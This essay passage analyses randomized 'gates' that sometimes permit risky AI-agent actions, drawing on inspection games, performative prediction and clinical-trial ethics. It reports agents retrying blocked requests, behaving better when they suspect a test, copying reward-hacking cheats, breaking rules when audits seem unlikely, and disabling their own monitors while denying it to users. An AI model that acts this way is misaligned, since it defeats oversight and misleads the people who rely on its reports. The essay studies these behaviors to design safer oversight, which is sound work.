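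| Learned risk model | Labeled examples and training | Resemblance to known dangers | Errors in the labels and the size of losses |
| Running the action on a copy | Building and isolating the copy | Technical damage | Effects on people and outside systems |
| Human review | Limited attention | Context such as legal duties | Actual outcomes |
| Delayed or undoable execution | Storage, delay and restoration | How often people object or need something back | Harm after the chance to undo it has passed |
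| Smaller scope | Some real harm | Real outcomes for a few cases | Harm that depends on scale |

Evidence generally gets more informative and harder to gather further down the table. Once a copy exists, each test of an action on it takes almost no effort and can rule out the action before anyone spends time reviewing it. A company could stop gathering evidence as soon as it found a good reason to block the action. For example, if deleting the old records from a copy breaks the billing system, the company doesn't need to ask a lawyer about them.

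If the deletions pass every test, the company may know that they break nothing, that no court order covers them and that customers rarely ask for such records within a year. It still won't know how much a customer who needed a record in year five would lose if no copy existed, because in almost every test the company could still get the record back. The uncertainty is greater for an email containing customers' passwords. A test can show exactly which passwords would leave the company, but not what the recipient would do with them.

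## How might agents respond to a gate that sometimes permits risky actions?

An agent's behavior can depend on the gate's rule, but most of the methods so far assume that a class of actions has the same severity under any rule. If an agent sometimes gets permission for a deletion that the gate usually blocks, it may ask more often or act differently when it suspects a trial. Other agents may copy it. An exploratory permission can therefore cause more harm than the permitted action alone, and its outcome can mislead the company about ordinary use.

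### Repeated requests

Suppose the gate permits each blocked deletion with a probability of 5%, and the agent repeats any request that fails. If every request gets its own independent draw, the chance that at least one of n requests succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each request has a 5% chance of being permitted, an agent that keeps asking has about a 64% chance of getting permission within 20 requests and 95% within 60. A company that expected to permit 5 deletions out of 100 would permit about 64 if every agent asked up to 20 times. This can happen even if the agents don't understand the gate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed.

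Retries also distort the data. Suppose half the cases come from agents that ask once, whose deletions do harm 2% of the time. The other half come from agents that ask up to 20 times, whose deletions do harm 20% of the time. The true average harm rate is 11%. If the gate treats every request as a separate case with a propensity of 5%, the persistent agents' cases count almost 13 times as much as the others, and the estimate is about 19%.

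The remedy, as with Stripe's checkout sessions, is to draw once per case. The gate makes a random draw when a deletion is first requested, stores the result where the agent can't change it, and gives the same answer to every later request for that deletion.

The company still has to decide what counts as the same case. A good definition depends on the action's effect, such as which records would be deleted, so that a reworded command or a request from a second agent gets the original decision. That decision also has to stay in force over time. If the gate made a new random draw every month, a deletion requested every month for a year would have a 46% chance of being permitted at least once.

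A block can also be a reason to involve a person. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* says not to retry a blocked workflow automatically and to have someone compare the agent's actions with the intended work. It adds that stopping a request doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

### Why inspectors check at random

Game theorists have studied a related problem, the *inspection game*, since the Cold War. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines it as a game in which an inspector checks whether another party follows the rules. The inspector hopes to deter violations and to detect any that occur.

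Suppose an agent must back up records before deleting them. Its training rewards fast work, so it acts as if it were collecting points. Skipping the backup gains it 1 point if nobody checks and loses it 4 if somebody does. Each check costs the company $5. A missing backup costs another $20 to fix if a check finds it, and $120 on average if nobody notices.

| | Agent makes the backup | Agent skips the backup |
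|---|---|---|
| Company checks | Company −$5, agent 0 | Company −$25, agent −4 |
| Company doesn't check | Company $0, agent 0 | Company −$120, agent +1 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the company always checks, the agent makes every backup and the checks waste money. If the company then stops checking, the agent does better by skipping backups, which makes checking worthwhile again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that in the only equilibrium of such a game, both sides choose at random.

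Let p be the probability of a check and q the probability that the agent skips the backup. Skipping earns the agent, on average,

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p

which equals the 0 points from making the backup when p is 20%. For the company, checking costs 5 + 20q and not checking costs 120q. These are equal when q is 5%. In equilibrium, the company therefore checks one deletion in five, the agent skips one backup in twenty, and the company loses $6 per deletion.

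The company can do better by announcing its policy and sticking to it. If it commits to checking 21% of deletions, the agent loses 0.05 points on average by skipping a backup, so it makes every backup. The company then pays only for the checks, about $1.05 per deletion. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove more generally that a player who can commit to a strategy first does at least as well as when both players choose at once.

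The company's commitment to keep checking must be believable, though. Once the agent makes every backup, the checks will find none missing, and the company will be tempted to stop checking. Software that selects the checks automatically would make the commitment more believable.

Leshem and Tabbach show that an enforcer sometimes does better by letting the offender move first and then adjusting enforcement to the actual level of violations than by committing in advance. That wouldn't help here, because the agent could skip just under 5% of backups. At that rate, checking isn't worth its cost, and the company would lose almost $6 per deletion.

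A company may also have a fixed number of checks to spread over a longer period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) solves this problem and finds that the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on how many violations the inspected party plans, or on knowing what happened when nobody was checking. If being caught only ends the game, with no further penalty, the inspector should make every possible set of inspection dates equally likely. In that case, with three checks in 30 nights, an agent that planned five violations would get away with 3.6 of them on average, so random checks deter poorly without a penalty for being caught.

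*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) stresses that the inspectee can manipulate the data the inspector relies on. A useful check therefore confirms that the backup exists instead of asking the agent whether it made one.

### Random permissions reward attempts

Randomizing permissions has the opposite effect on incentives. If a shortcut is worth 1 point, the gate permits it with probability e, and a blocked request costs the agent k points, then asking is worth

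e × 1 − (1 − e) × k

on average. More checks make breaking a rule less attractive, but more permissions make asking to break it more attractive. If a blocked request costs nothing, any chance of permission makes asking worthwhile.

At a 5% chance of permission, a penalty of just over 0.05 points per blocked request would remove the incentive. But it would also discourage agents from proposing harmless actions that the gate blocks by mistake, and these are the cases the company is trying to find. It would be better to ensure that the agent gains nothing from an exploratory permission. For example, an employee could pick deletions at random from last month's blocked requests and run them after the agents' sessions have ended. This works for old records, which change little in a month, but not for an urgent server restart.

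For the same reason, announcing random checks in advance usually helps, but telling agents the odds of an exploratory permission encourages them to request risky actions. If agents learn the odds anyway, the gate can limit the damage by making only one random draw per case, so that repeating a request gains them nothing.

Even announcing checks can backfire if the checks are too rare. In the example, an agent that knows the company checks only 10% of deletions gains half a point on average by skipping a backup. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports this effect in language models acting as purchasing assistants. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers, which cost at least $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when its instructions didn't mention enforcement. When they added that an audit was unlikely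 and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. It returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was larger.

People may respond less sharply to changes in enforcement than game theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, moved participants between groups with different chances of inspection and different fines. Compliance changed less than the theory predicted, and a simple model of imperfect reasoning explained the difference.

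### Trials that the agent recognizes

If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, exploration makes a class of actions look safer than it is. Let s be the share of trials that the agent recognizes. The measured harm rate is then

s × (rate in recognized trials) + (1 − s) × (rate in ordinary use)

Suppose an agent's deletions cause harm 10% of the time in ordinary use but 1% of the time when it recognizes a trial. If it recognizes 90% of trials, the company measures a harm rate of 1.9%. After 1,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound would be just under 3%, so a gate with a 5% limit would certify deletions as safe. More trials would bring the bound closer to 1.9%, even though the rate in ordinary use is 10%.

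OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra calls this kind of behavior "oversight gaming". A model reasons about how someone is grading, rewarding or monitoring it, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result was supposed to mean. OpenAI measures such reasoning only when the model writes it down, so the measurement could miss a model that reacts to a test without mentioning the test.

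A good test result may also fail to predict behavior in a different situation. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases in a test based on an earlier break-in by OpenAI's agents, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. A month later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor during real work. Removing a monitor is a different kind of overreach from going beyond a target, so this doesn't show that the model had recognized the test.

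Exploratory permissions have an advantage over staged tests because they occur during real work. But if an agent has seen the gate block a command many times, a sudden permission is a clue that it is being tested. The gate should therefore give exploratory permissions in the same words and at the same speed as ordinary ones. The company can also show a notice about monitoring in a random half of sessions. If agents do less harm in that half, they are responding to the notice, and the trials probably understate the danger.

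### When the rule changes what agents propose

A gate can change the mix of actions it receives even if no single agent is trying to get around it. Suppose a gate permits deletions that come with a detailed explanation, because these have rarely done harm. Users keep the prompts that get work done, so more agents start giving detailed explanations, including for dangerous deletions. A detailed explanation then becomes weaker evidence that a deletion is safe.

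Machine-learning researchers call this *performative prediction*, because using a model changes the population it makes predictions about. A rule is *stable* if it is the best rule for the population it produces. Suppose that, for any two rules, retraining on the populations they produce gives new rules that differ by at most η times as much as the original two. If η is below 1 and the company sees every outcome, repeated retraining converges to a stable rule.

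Valdrighi and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail if outcomes are missing for rejected cases. In their remedy, the model assumes a range of possible outcomes for each rejected case and minimizes the worst loss within that range. If the missing outcomes can shift any one retraining by at most κ, the rule eventually stays within

κ / (1 − η)

of the stable one. If κ is 0.1, this distance is 0.2 when η is 0.5 and 1 when η is 0.9. The more strongly agents respond to the gate, the more the missing outcomes matter.

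In a simulation of lending with 100,000 applicants per round, the method came closer to the stable rule than retraining on accepted applicants alone. It narrowed the ranges for rejected applicants by assuming that similar people have similar chances of repaying. But a lender that follows a fixed cutoff can't learn from accepted cases how quickly those chances change from one person to the next. When Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this from data, they used a small group of randomly accepted applicants, so the method may still require some exploration. A stable rule can also be far from the best one. Valdrighi and colleagues leave the use of randomized acceptance throughout the process to future work.

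### What a permission teaches other agents

Agents that share a log can learn from one another's permissions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were forbidden to write code just to pass that test and were told to report a task they couldn't complete.

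Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work, and 94% of those that had seen a cheat the system accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

When Vaid added a line to the record of the same cheat saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat also cheated. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't say whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82% did if it said it had been.

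The effect carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all the tasks involved programming with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. Passing a test is different from getting a gate's permission beforehand. Still, seeing in a log that the gate had permitted a normally forbidden deletion could have a similar effect.

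If it did, one permission could lead to many. Suppose 20 agents read each entry, half of them propose a similar deletion of other records, and the gate permits 5% of these. Each permission leads to 20 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5 more, so every planned permission results in an average of two, including itself. With 50 readers, each permission would lead to 1.25 more, and the number would keep growing until the gate ran out of agents or someone stepped in. Limiting the gate to one draw per case doesn't prevent this, because each deletion is a new case, but a cap on exploratory permissions for the whole class does. The company could also keep these permissions out of logs that agents read, although Vaid didn't test whether removing a cheat from the record stops it from spreading.

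An agent can also read permission into instructions that don't grant it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases that OpenAI described in October 2026. In both, agents considered whether to keep safeguards in place but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent had been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and later cited that instruction when it switched off automatic alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor to make a program match a reference version, then told the user it hadn't.

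*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, but had not determined whether the agents were overzealous or tended to evade monitoring. Under either explanation, an exploratory permission should specify the exact action, the records it covers and when it expires. The gate should check each later action against those limits without relying on the agent's interpretation.

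### Telling strategy from habit

Many agents may not respond strategically. An agent that starts each session with no memory can't learn how often the gate permits risky actions unless something in its training or instructions reveals it. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash always followed the regulation when it was worded as a command, even when an audit was unlikely and the fine was small. The inspection game may be a poor model of such agents, and a gate designed to counter strategic agents may miss useful exploration.

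Some of Vaid's results also look more like imitation than calculation. For one model, adding a note that the record was for information only lowered copying slightly, from 86% to 80%. Agents also copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected, although the record gave them little reason to expect approval. Imitation and simple persistence can still multiply permissions, so one draw per case and a cap on permissions for the class make sense whether agents imitate or calculate.

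To tell the two apart, a company could run experiments with harmless actions in an isolated copy of its system:

| What the company changes at random | If agents are strategic | If agents act from habit |
|---|---|---|
| The stated chance that a request will succeed | They ask more when the chance is higher | They ask about equally often |
| Visible signs of monitoring | They behave better when they see the signs | They behave the same |
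| The stated chance and size of a penalty | They break the rule when it pays | They follow or break it regardless |
| Whether the log shows a permission that can't apply to them | They ignore it | They may copy it |

Small differences take many sessions to detect. The company would need about 430 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in forbidden requests from 5% to 10% of sessions.

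Reading the agents' explanations is quicker but less reliable. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiments, 96% of violations came with reasoning that mentioned the regulation, so a reviewer could often spot them. But two of the most compliant models had the highest shares of violations with no mention of it in their reasoning. Vaid warns that written reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behavior, and gives more weight to the experiments that changed only the label on the cheat.

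## Is it ethical to expose people to a risk at random in order to measure it?

When a gate permits the deletion of a record as an experiment, anyone who may need that record becomes a subject of the experiment. Medical researchers have long faced this problem, because the only way to find out what a new treatment does to people is to give it to some of them.

### Clinical equipoise

Doctors have a duty to give each patient the best treatment they know of. A randomized trial seems to conflict with that duty, since chance decides who gets which treatment. The usual answer is that the doctors must be in *equipoise*, meaning they are uncertain which treatment is better.

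Freedman (1987) points out in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* that if equipoise requires exactly balanced evidence, hardly any trial can start or finish, because a single result or even a hunch upsets the balance. He therefore proposes *clinical equipoise*, which exists when experts disagree about which treatment is better. Doctors who prefer one treatment may then still enroll patients, as long as they recognize that competent colleagues prefer the other. The trial must also have a reasonable chance of settling the disagreement.

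A gate that estimates an 80% chance that a class of actions is harmful is not itself in equipoise, but its estimate doesn't settle whether there is equipoise among experts, just as one doctor's doesn't. If experienced database engineers disagree about whether agents should delete seven-year-old records, and both sides have evidence, a trial could meet Freedman's standard even though the gate blocks the deletions. If every engineer agrees that an action should be blocked, as they presumably would about emailing passwords to a stranger, there is no equipoise and no case for a trial. Freedman reached the same conclusion about Laetrile, a quack remedy whose supporters were pressing for trials.

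Requiring a trial to settle the disagreement rules out many small experiments. If the engineers disagree about whether deletions do severe harm more than once in 10,000 uses, 100 harmless deletions shouldn't persuade anyone, and the company would have put 100 customers at risk for nothing.

Freedman also rejected some researchers' suggestion that doctors could stay in equipoise by letting only a separate committee see the interim results. He argued that doctors must look for information that bears on a patient's treatment, so agreeing not to look would be unethical. By the same reasoning, a company that never checks whether its exploratory permissions hurt anyone can't use its uncertainty as a defense.

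Franklin Miller and Howard Brody (2003) reject equipoise as the test. In *A Critique of Clinical Equipoise*, they argue that it wrongly applies the ethics of treatment to research. In their view, researchers may offer participants less than the best known care if the knowledge is valuable, the risks are reasonable and nobody is exploiting the participants. A company could then run a trial even if its gate predicted harm, but the consent of the people at risk would matter much more.

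### First-in-human trials

When a drug has never been given to a person, experts have no human results to disagree about. The first volunteers are often healthy, so the drug can't improve their health either. Researchers protect them mainly by limiting how many people receive the drug and how much they receive. EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), from the European Medicines Agency, describes the usual procedure for healthy volunteers:

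1. Start with a dose below the one expected to have the drug's intended effect.
2. Give it to one volunteer, or to one volunteer while another gets a placebo, and wait.
3. Review the results before treating the rest of a small group.
4. Review that group's results before giving the next group a higher dose.
5. Stop if one volunteer has a serious reaction to the drug, such as one that threatens life or requires a hospital stay. Also stop if two volunteers in a group have severe reactions that fall short of this.

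Researchers must also set a maximum exposure in advance. After a drug trial in London ended in disaster on March 13, 2006, it became standard to give a new drug to one volunteer first. In that trial, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, and two others received a placebo. The dose was only 1/500 of the amount that had appeared safe in animals (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*).

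Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated the men, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006) that the infusions were ten minutes apart and that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after an infusion. All six had received the drug within about an hour, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect most of the others. Within 16 hours, all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They survived, but one lost his toes and some of his fingers, according to the NZ Herald.

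The drug's developer had foreseen a possible "cytokine storm", the immune reaction the men suffered, but considered the risk low. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) found that neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee had questioned the short intervals between volunteers. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a British government inquiry recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to only one person and allowing time for any reaction to develop.

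### Why one person goes first

The Royal Statistical Society uses two imaginary researchers to show when waiting is most valuable. Jones is certain that a drug causes a bad reaction in 0.9% of people. Smith thinks the rate is probably 0.1% but sees a 1% chance that it is 80%. Both give the first volunteer about a 0.9% chance of a bad reaction. If that volunteer reacts badly, Jones's estimate for the next volunteer stays at 0.9%, while Smith's rises to 71%.

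Suppose the trial has six volunteers. If Smith is right about the odds, treating everyone at once causes 0.054 bad reactions on average, while treating them one at a time and stopping after the first reaction causes 0.016. If Jones is right, going one at a time makes almost no difference (0.053 instead of 0.054). A gate should therefore permit actions one at a time when their class could be either nearly harmless or very dangerous, though this prevents little harm if the class is known to do harm occasionally.

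Running trials one at a time also works only if harm appears before the next trial begins. Attarwala describes a trial of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. An earlier study lasting up to four weeks had revealed no liver damage, but in the 13th week of the later trial, one patient's liver began to fail. The researchers took every patient off the drug, but five died and two others needed liver transplants.

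Waiting for delayed harm can make exploration very slow. Suppose a gate permits 300 deletions in groups of 1, 10, 100 and 189, and waits after each group for any harm to appear. If harm appears within 60 days, the trial takes about eight months. If harm can take a year to appear, the trial takes four years.

The medical stopping rule is also strict. If an action does serious harm 1% of the time and the company considers that acceptable, a trial of 100 uses would still have a 63% chance of being stopped. This protects people but causes more false blocks. However, the EMA lets researchers restart a trial if a review shows that it meets conditions they set in advance. If it doesn't, they can apply to change the plan. A gate could similarly treat the first harm as a reason to investigate rather than as proof that the class of actions is too risky.

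### Making volunteers ill on purpose

In a *human challenge trial*, researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a disease such as malaria or influenza, often to test a vaccine. This is the hardest medical parallel for a gate, because nobody thinks the infection is good for the volunteer. *The Future of Flu*, a review of influenza challenge trials, says that these trials offer participants no direct benefit, so only the benefit to society can justify them. It adds that researchers shouldn't use them if animal or laboratory tests could answer the question.

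The case for allowing these trials is that the volunteers consent, the research question is important and the risk is limited. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, which argued for infecting volunteers with COVID-19, proposed recruiting healthy people from low-risk age groups who were likely to catch the disease anyway, and monitoring them closely. It also considered whether the risk fell below a cap that would apply regardless of the trial's value or the volunteers' willingness. *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* puts the risk of death in a COVID-19 challenge trial at 8.2 in 100,000.

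Human challenge trials have a good safety record. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* found no reported deaths in recent trials and very few lasting injuries, although many volunteers have severe symptoms for a short time and some complications may go unpublished. In *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies* (Jamrozik, Littler and colleagues), a World Health Organization working group set out eight criteria for COVID-19 challenge trials, including public consultation and expert review as well as informed consent.

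A gate could meet similar standards if a customer volunteered some unimportant files for a trial. But challenge trials are acceptable largely because doctors already know roughly how dangerous the infection is for the people they recruit. A gate often explores because nobody knows how severe the harm could be, so its operators may be unable to show that the risk is below any cap.

### Users can consent, but third parties usually can't

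A company can ask its customers whether they want to take part. The Royal Statistical Society recommends a standard it calls "open protocol, hidden allocation", under which volunteers learn everything about a trial except which treatment they were randomly assigned. It also recommends stating risks in numbers and insuring every healthy volunteer. In the TGN1412 trial, as far as the Society knew, nobody had explicitly told the volunteers that only two of the eight would get the placebo.

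A company could meet this standard by telling customers how often the gate will permit a risky deletion, what they might lose and how to leave the trial. It can keep the odds from the agents, which might otherwise make risky requests more often.

The customer's consent doesn't cover other people the agent might harm. Suppose an accounting firm agrees to a trial and the agent deletes payroll files that the firm's clients need for their employees' taxes. The employees have never heard of the agent, and the company running the gate may not know who they are.

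Challenge trials have a similar problem, since volunteers can infect other people. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* reports that some ethicists want researchers to get consent from identifiable people at risk. Researchers can avoid needing this consent by reducing the risk to others almost to zero. For example, they have run malaria trials in cities without mosquitoes that can spread the disease. The accounting firm could likewise limit the trial to files about its own business and block the agent from sending anything outside the firm.

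Outside medicine, companies often experiment on people without asking for their consent. *Experiments and Consent* (jefftk, 2019) responds to a complaint that testing self-driving cars on public roads violates research ethics, and points out that most fields neither require informed consent nor customarily seek it. A pedestrian could still have grounds to object, even if the practice is common. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) argues that companies' growing use of experiments gives them significant responsibilities, and proposes a framework for governing the experiments.

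Software that decides for itself when to experiment makes oversight harder. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) called the ethical questions about such systems urgent because the systems affect services that large populations depend on, including transportation. An exploring gate is one such system. Its designers may approve the rule for exploring once, and after that no person considers whether a particular trial is fair to the customer it affects.

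### What EU law requires

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets rules for testing AI systems in real-world conditions when they are meant for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A provider that wants to run such a test outside a supervised "sandbox" must submit a plan to the authorities and get their approval. In some cases, no reply within 30 days counts as approval. A test can last six months and can be extended once for another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

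Article 61 requires informed consent before the test. Participants must be told its purpose, its duration, any inconvenience it may cause and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Article 60 makes an exception for law enforcement when asking for consent would prevent the test, but then the test must not affect the participants negatively.

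An agent that maintains a customer database would usually fall outside these articles because that isn't a high-risk use. The requirement that decisions be reversible is still a useful standard for any gate. It would allow a trial deletion with a tested backup but not a trial email containing someone's medical history. But the consent rules protect people who take part in the test, and a person whose address leaks during someone else's test may not count as a participant.

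### Is the problem the risk or the lottery?

Exposing people to a risk and choosing them at random are separate decisions. Suppose agents propose 100 deletions, each with a 20% chance of doing harm, and the company wants to allow five to observe the results. It should expect one of the five to do harm, whether it draws them by lottery or picks them by hand.

A lottery can make this risk look smaller than it is. The Royal Statistical Society imagines a rule that no volunteer may face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious side effect, and a drug that causes such a side effect in 1 in 5,000 people. If the researchers recruit a second volunteer and toss a coin to decide who gets a placebo, each volunteer's risk falls to 1 in 10,000, but the expected number of side effects stays the same. The Society therefore recommends judging a trial by the expected number of serious side effects as well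 as by the risk to each volunteer. In the example of the 100 deletions, each customer has only a 1% chance of harm before the draw, but the company should still count the one harm it expects.

One argument for the lottery is fairness. The philosopher John Broome, in *Fairness* (1990), argues that when people have equal claims to something that not all can have, a lottery gives each claim some weight. Customers with equal claims to avoid a risk could likewise share the chance of bearing it. A lottery also stops the company from picking the customers least likely to complain or sue, and it produces unbiased evidence.

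The main argument against random exposure is that the company permits a harm it foresaw and has no reason for permitting it in that case. If a gate permits a deletion because it misclassified the record as unimportant, the company can at least tell the customer that it thought the deletion was safe. After an exploratory permission, the company would have to say that the gate predicted harm but permitted the deletion at random.

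The company does have a reason for the policy as a whole, which is to learn, but that reason may strengthen the customer's complaint. Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences*, argues that harming people is harder to justify when the harm results from deliberately involving them to serve one's own purpose. When the company permits a risky action to explore, it involves the customer to see what happens. It would be glad if nothing went wrong, but it is still using the customer's exposure as evidence.

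Broome's argument also applies only to people with equal claims. A customer with a backup has much less to lose than one without, so giving both the same chance of selection would be unfair. The company could instead hold the lottery among customers who have agreed and can recover their records.

This makes the evidence less general. Suppose 20% of customers qualify, and deletions would harm 1% of them and 6% of the others. The average across all customers is 5%, but a trial limited to those who qualify would measure about 1%. That result would justify permitting deletions only for customers like the volunteers, so the gate should keep blocking deletions for everyone else.

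### Before and after the draw

Philosophers disagree about when a risk has to be justifiable to the person who bears it. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) proposes that an act is wrong if it can't be justified to each person by principles that no one could reasonably reject. On an *ex ante* reading, whether a risk is justifiable depends on each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. On an *ex post* reading, it depends on what actually happens to each person.

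Suppose a company has 10,000 customers and explores by permitting deletions for ten of them, chosen at random. Each deletion has a 10% chance of costing the customer $5,000. The trial has a 50% chance of leading to a better service worth $20 to every customer.

| | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Any customer before the draw | $10 | $0.50 |
| A chosen customer after the draw | $10 | $500 |
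| A customer whose record turns out to matter | $10 | $5,000 |

Before the draw, the trial is in everyone's interest. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends the ex ante view, which can explain why a vaccination program is acceptable when it improves every child's prospects, even though it will almost certainly harm a few children. Sophia Reibetanz's *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998) argues instead that if we know somebody will suffer a harm, that person's complaint should count in full. On Reibetanz's view, one customer would have a complaint worth $5,000, while nobody else has more than $20 at stake.

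The ex post view makes it hard to explain why we may build roads or fly airplanes, since both will eventually kill someone. The problem with the ex ante view is that it seems to permit choosing people at random for lethal medical experiments if the results would save many more. Frick answers this with a *decomposition test*. When an action has several stages, the person acting must be able to justify each stage to everyone at the time. The lethal experiments fail this test because, although choosing people by lottery may improve everyone's prospects, experimenting on those chosen doesn't improve theirs.

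The company's trial fails this test too. Once the company has drawn the ten customers, each faces an expected loss of $500 for an expected gain of $10. Vaccination passes because the doctors never vaccinate a child they know will do badly.

The customer has little reason to care whether an employee or a program acts on the result of the draw. This weakens a reply the company might make, that nobody makes a decision after the draw because its gate draws and permits the deletion in one automatic step. If the company paid each chosen customer $500 and they freely accepted, the trial could pass, since each would then have a reason to take part even after the draw.

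### Fiduciary bandits

Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019) express this kind of protection mathematically in *Fiduciary Bandits*. They study a system that recommends options to users who arrive one after another, as a navigation app does with routes. Each user has a default, the option they would choose without the system.

| Guarantee | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| Delegate | Recommend only the option that currently looks best for the user |
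| Ex post individual rationality | Recommend any option that looks at least as good as the default |
| Ex ante individual rationality | Choose by a lottery that is at least as good as the default on average |

Suppose there are three routes. The default route has a reward of 0 to 30, route B of 0 to 20 and route C of 0 to 10. Every whole number in a route's range is equally likely, so the average rewards are 15, 10 and 5. Each route's reward stays fixed once somebody has discovered it.

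The first user takes the default route, which turns out to be worth 8. Under the ex post guarantee, the app can send the next user along B, which is worth 10 on average, but not along C. Under the ex ante guarantee, it can also try C by recommending B with probability 60% and C with probability 40%, because

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8

A user whom the lottery sends along route C can expect only 5 and would have done better without the app. The ex ante guarantee therefore allows what Frick's test forbids. The ex post guarantee prevents this, but "ex post" here means after the draw and before the trip, so a user who takes route B may still get 0.

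These guarantees can prevent valuable learning. If the default route turns out to be worth 11, none of them allows the app to explore, because neither alternative is worth more than 10 on average. But B has a 43% chance of being worth more than 11. One user sent along B would lose 1 on average, and every later user would gain about 2.1 on average from being able to switch. With 1,000 later users, protecting that one user means the others miss out on about 2,100 in total.

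How much the ex ante guarantee reduces rewards depends on the problem. Bahar and colleagues prove that with 30 options and rewards from 0 to 30, a system without any guarantee can in some cases do about 19 times as well as the best system with the guarantee. In a case where the default starts out only slightly better than the alternatives, the ratio is at most 8 to 7. Their algorithm approaches the best possible results under the guarantee as the number of users grows.

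For a customer who bears all the consequences of an agent's action, blocking the action is the default and is worth 0. In the earlier worked example, a first permission has an expected value of −7, so any lottery between permitting and blocking has a negative expected value and is unacceptable. If the agent could instead do something worth 1 to the same customer, the gate could choose that seven times out of eight and permit the risky action once. The average would then be exactly 0, so the customer would gain nothing from the agent on average. A third party who gets no benefit from the agent can't be compensated this way, so the guarantee forbids exposing them to any expected loss.

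### Why people dislike experiments

People may also object to experiments for reasons that don't hold up. Meyer, Heck and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, 2019). In one scenario, a hospital could print safety precautions for doctors either on their badges or on a poster. Participants often thought it appropriate to introduce either one for every patient without testing it, but inappropriate to randomly assign patients to the two to see which worked better. Educated participants and relevant professionals reacted similarly.

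Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied that such averages can mislead. Suppose one person rates the badge 5 and the poster 1, and another does the reverse. Each policy averages 3. If each person rates the experiment as low as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 1, even though neither objects to experimenting as such.

To test this explanation, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked the same people about the policies and the experiment. In five studies with 1,955 participants, people often disapproved of the experiment despite approving of both policies. So the explanation accounts for only part of the original result.

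If customers react similarly, a company might get fewer complaints by loosening its gate for everyone without a test than by trying the change on a random 5%. That would be a bad reason to skip the trial, since loosening the gate for everyone exposes twenty times as many people. But these studies don't discredit all objections to exploratory permissions, because their participants approved of both policies, whereas an exploratory permission exposes someone to an action that the gate would normally block as too dangerous.

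### Blocking harms people too

Blocking an action can also harm people, although the discussion so far has treated it as the safe default. Suppose a clinic's agent could forward test results to specialists immediately, but the gate blocks this because the results are confidential, so staff forward them by hand a few days later. If the clinic handles 10,000 results a year and the delay seriously harms one patient in 1,000, blocking harms ten patients a year. If the agent would send one result in 5,000 to the wrong person, and each error caused equally serious harm, permitting the action would harm two patients a year.

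Nobody chose those ten patients, and their names don't appear in the gate's log. If an exploratory permission went wrong, there would be an obvious victim and somebody to blame, so the clinic may prefer to keep the block even though it does five times as much harm.

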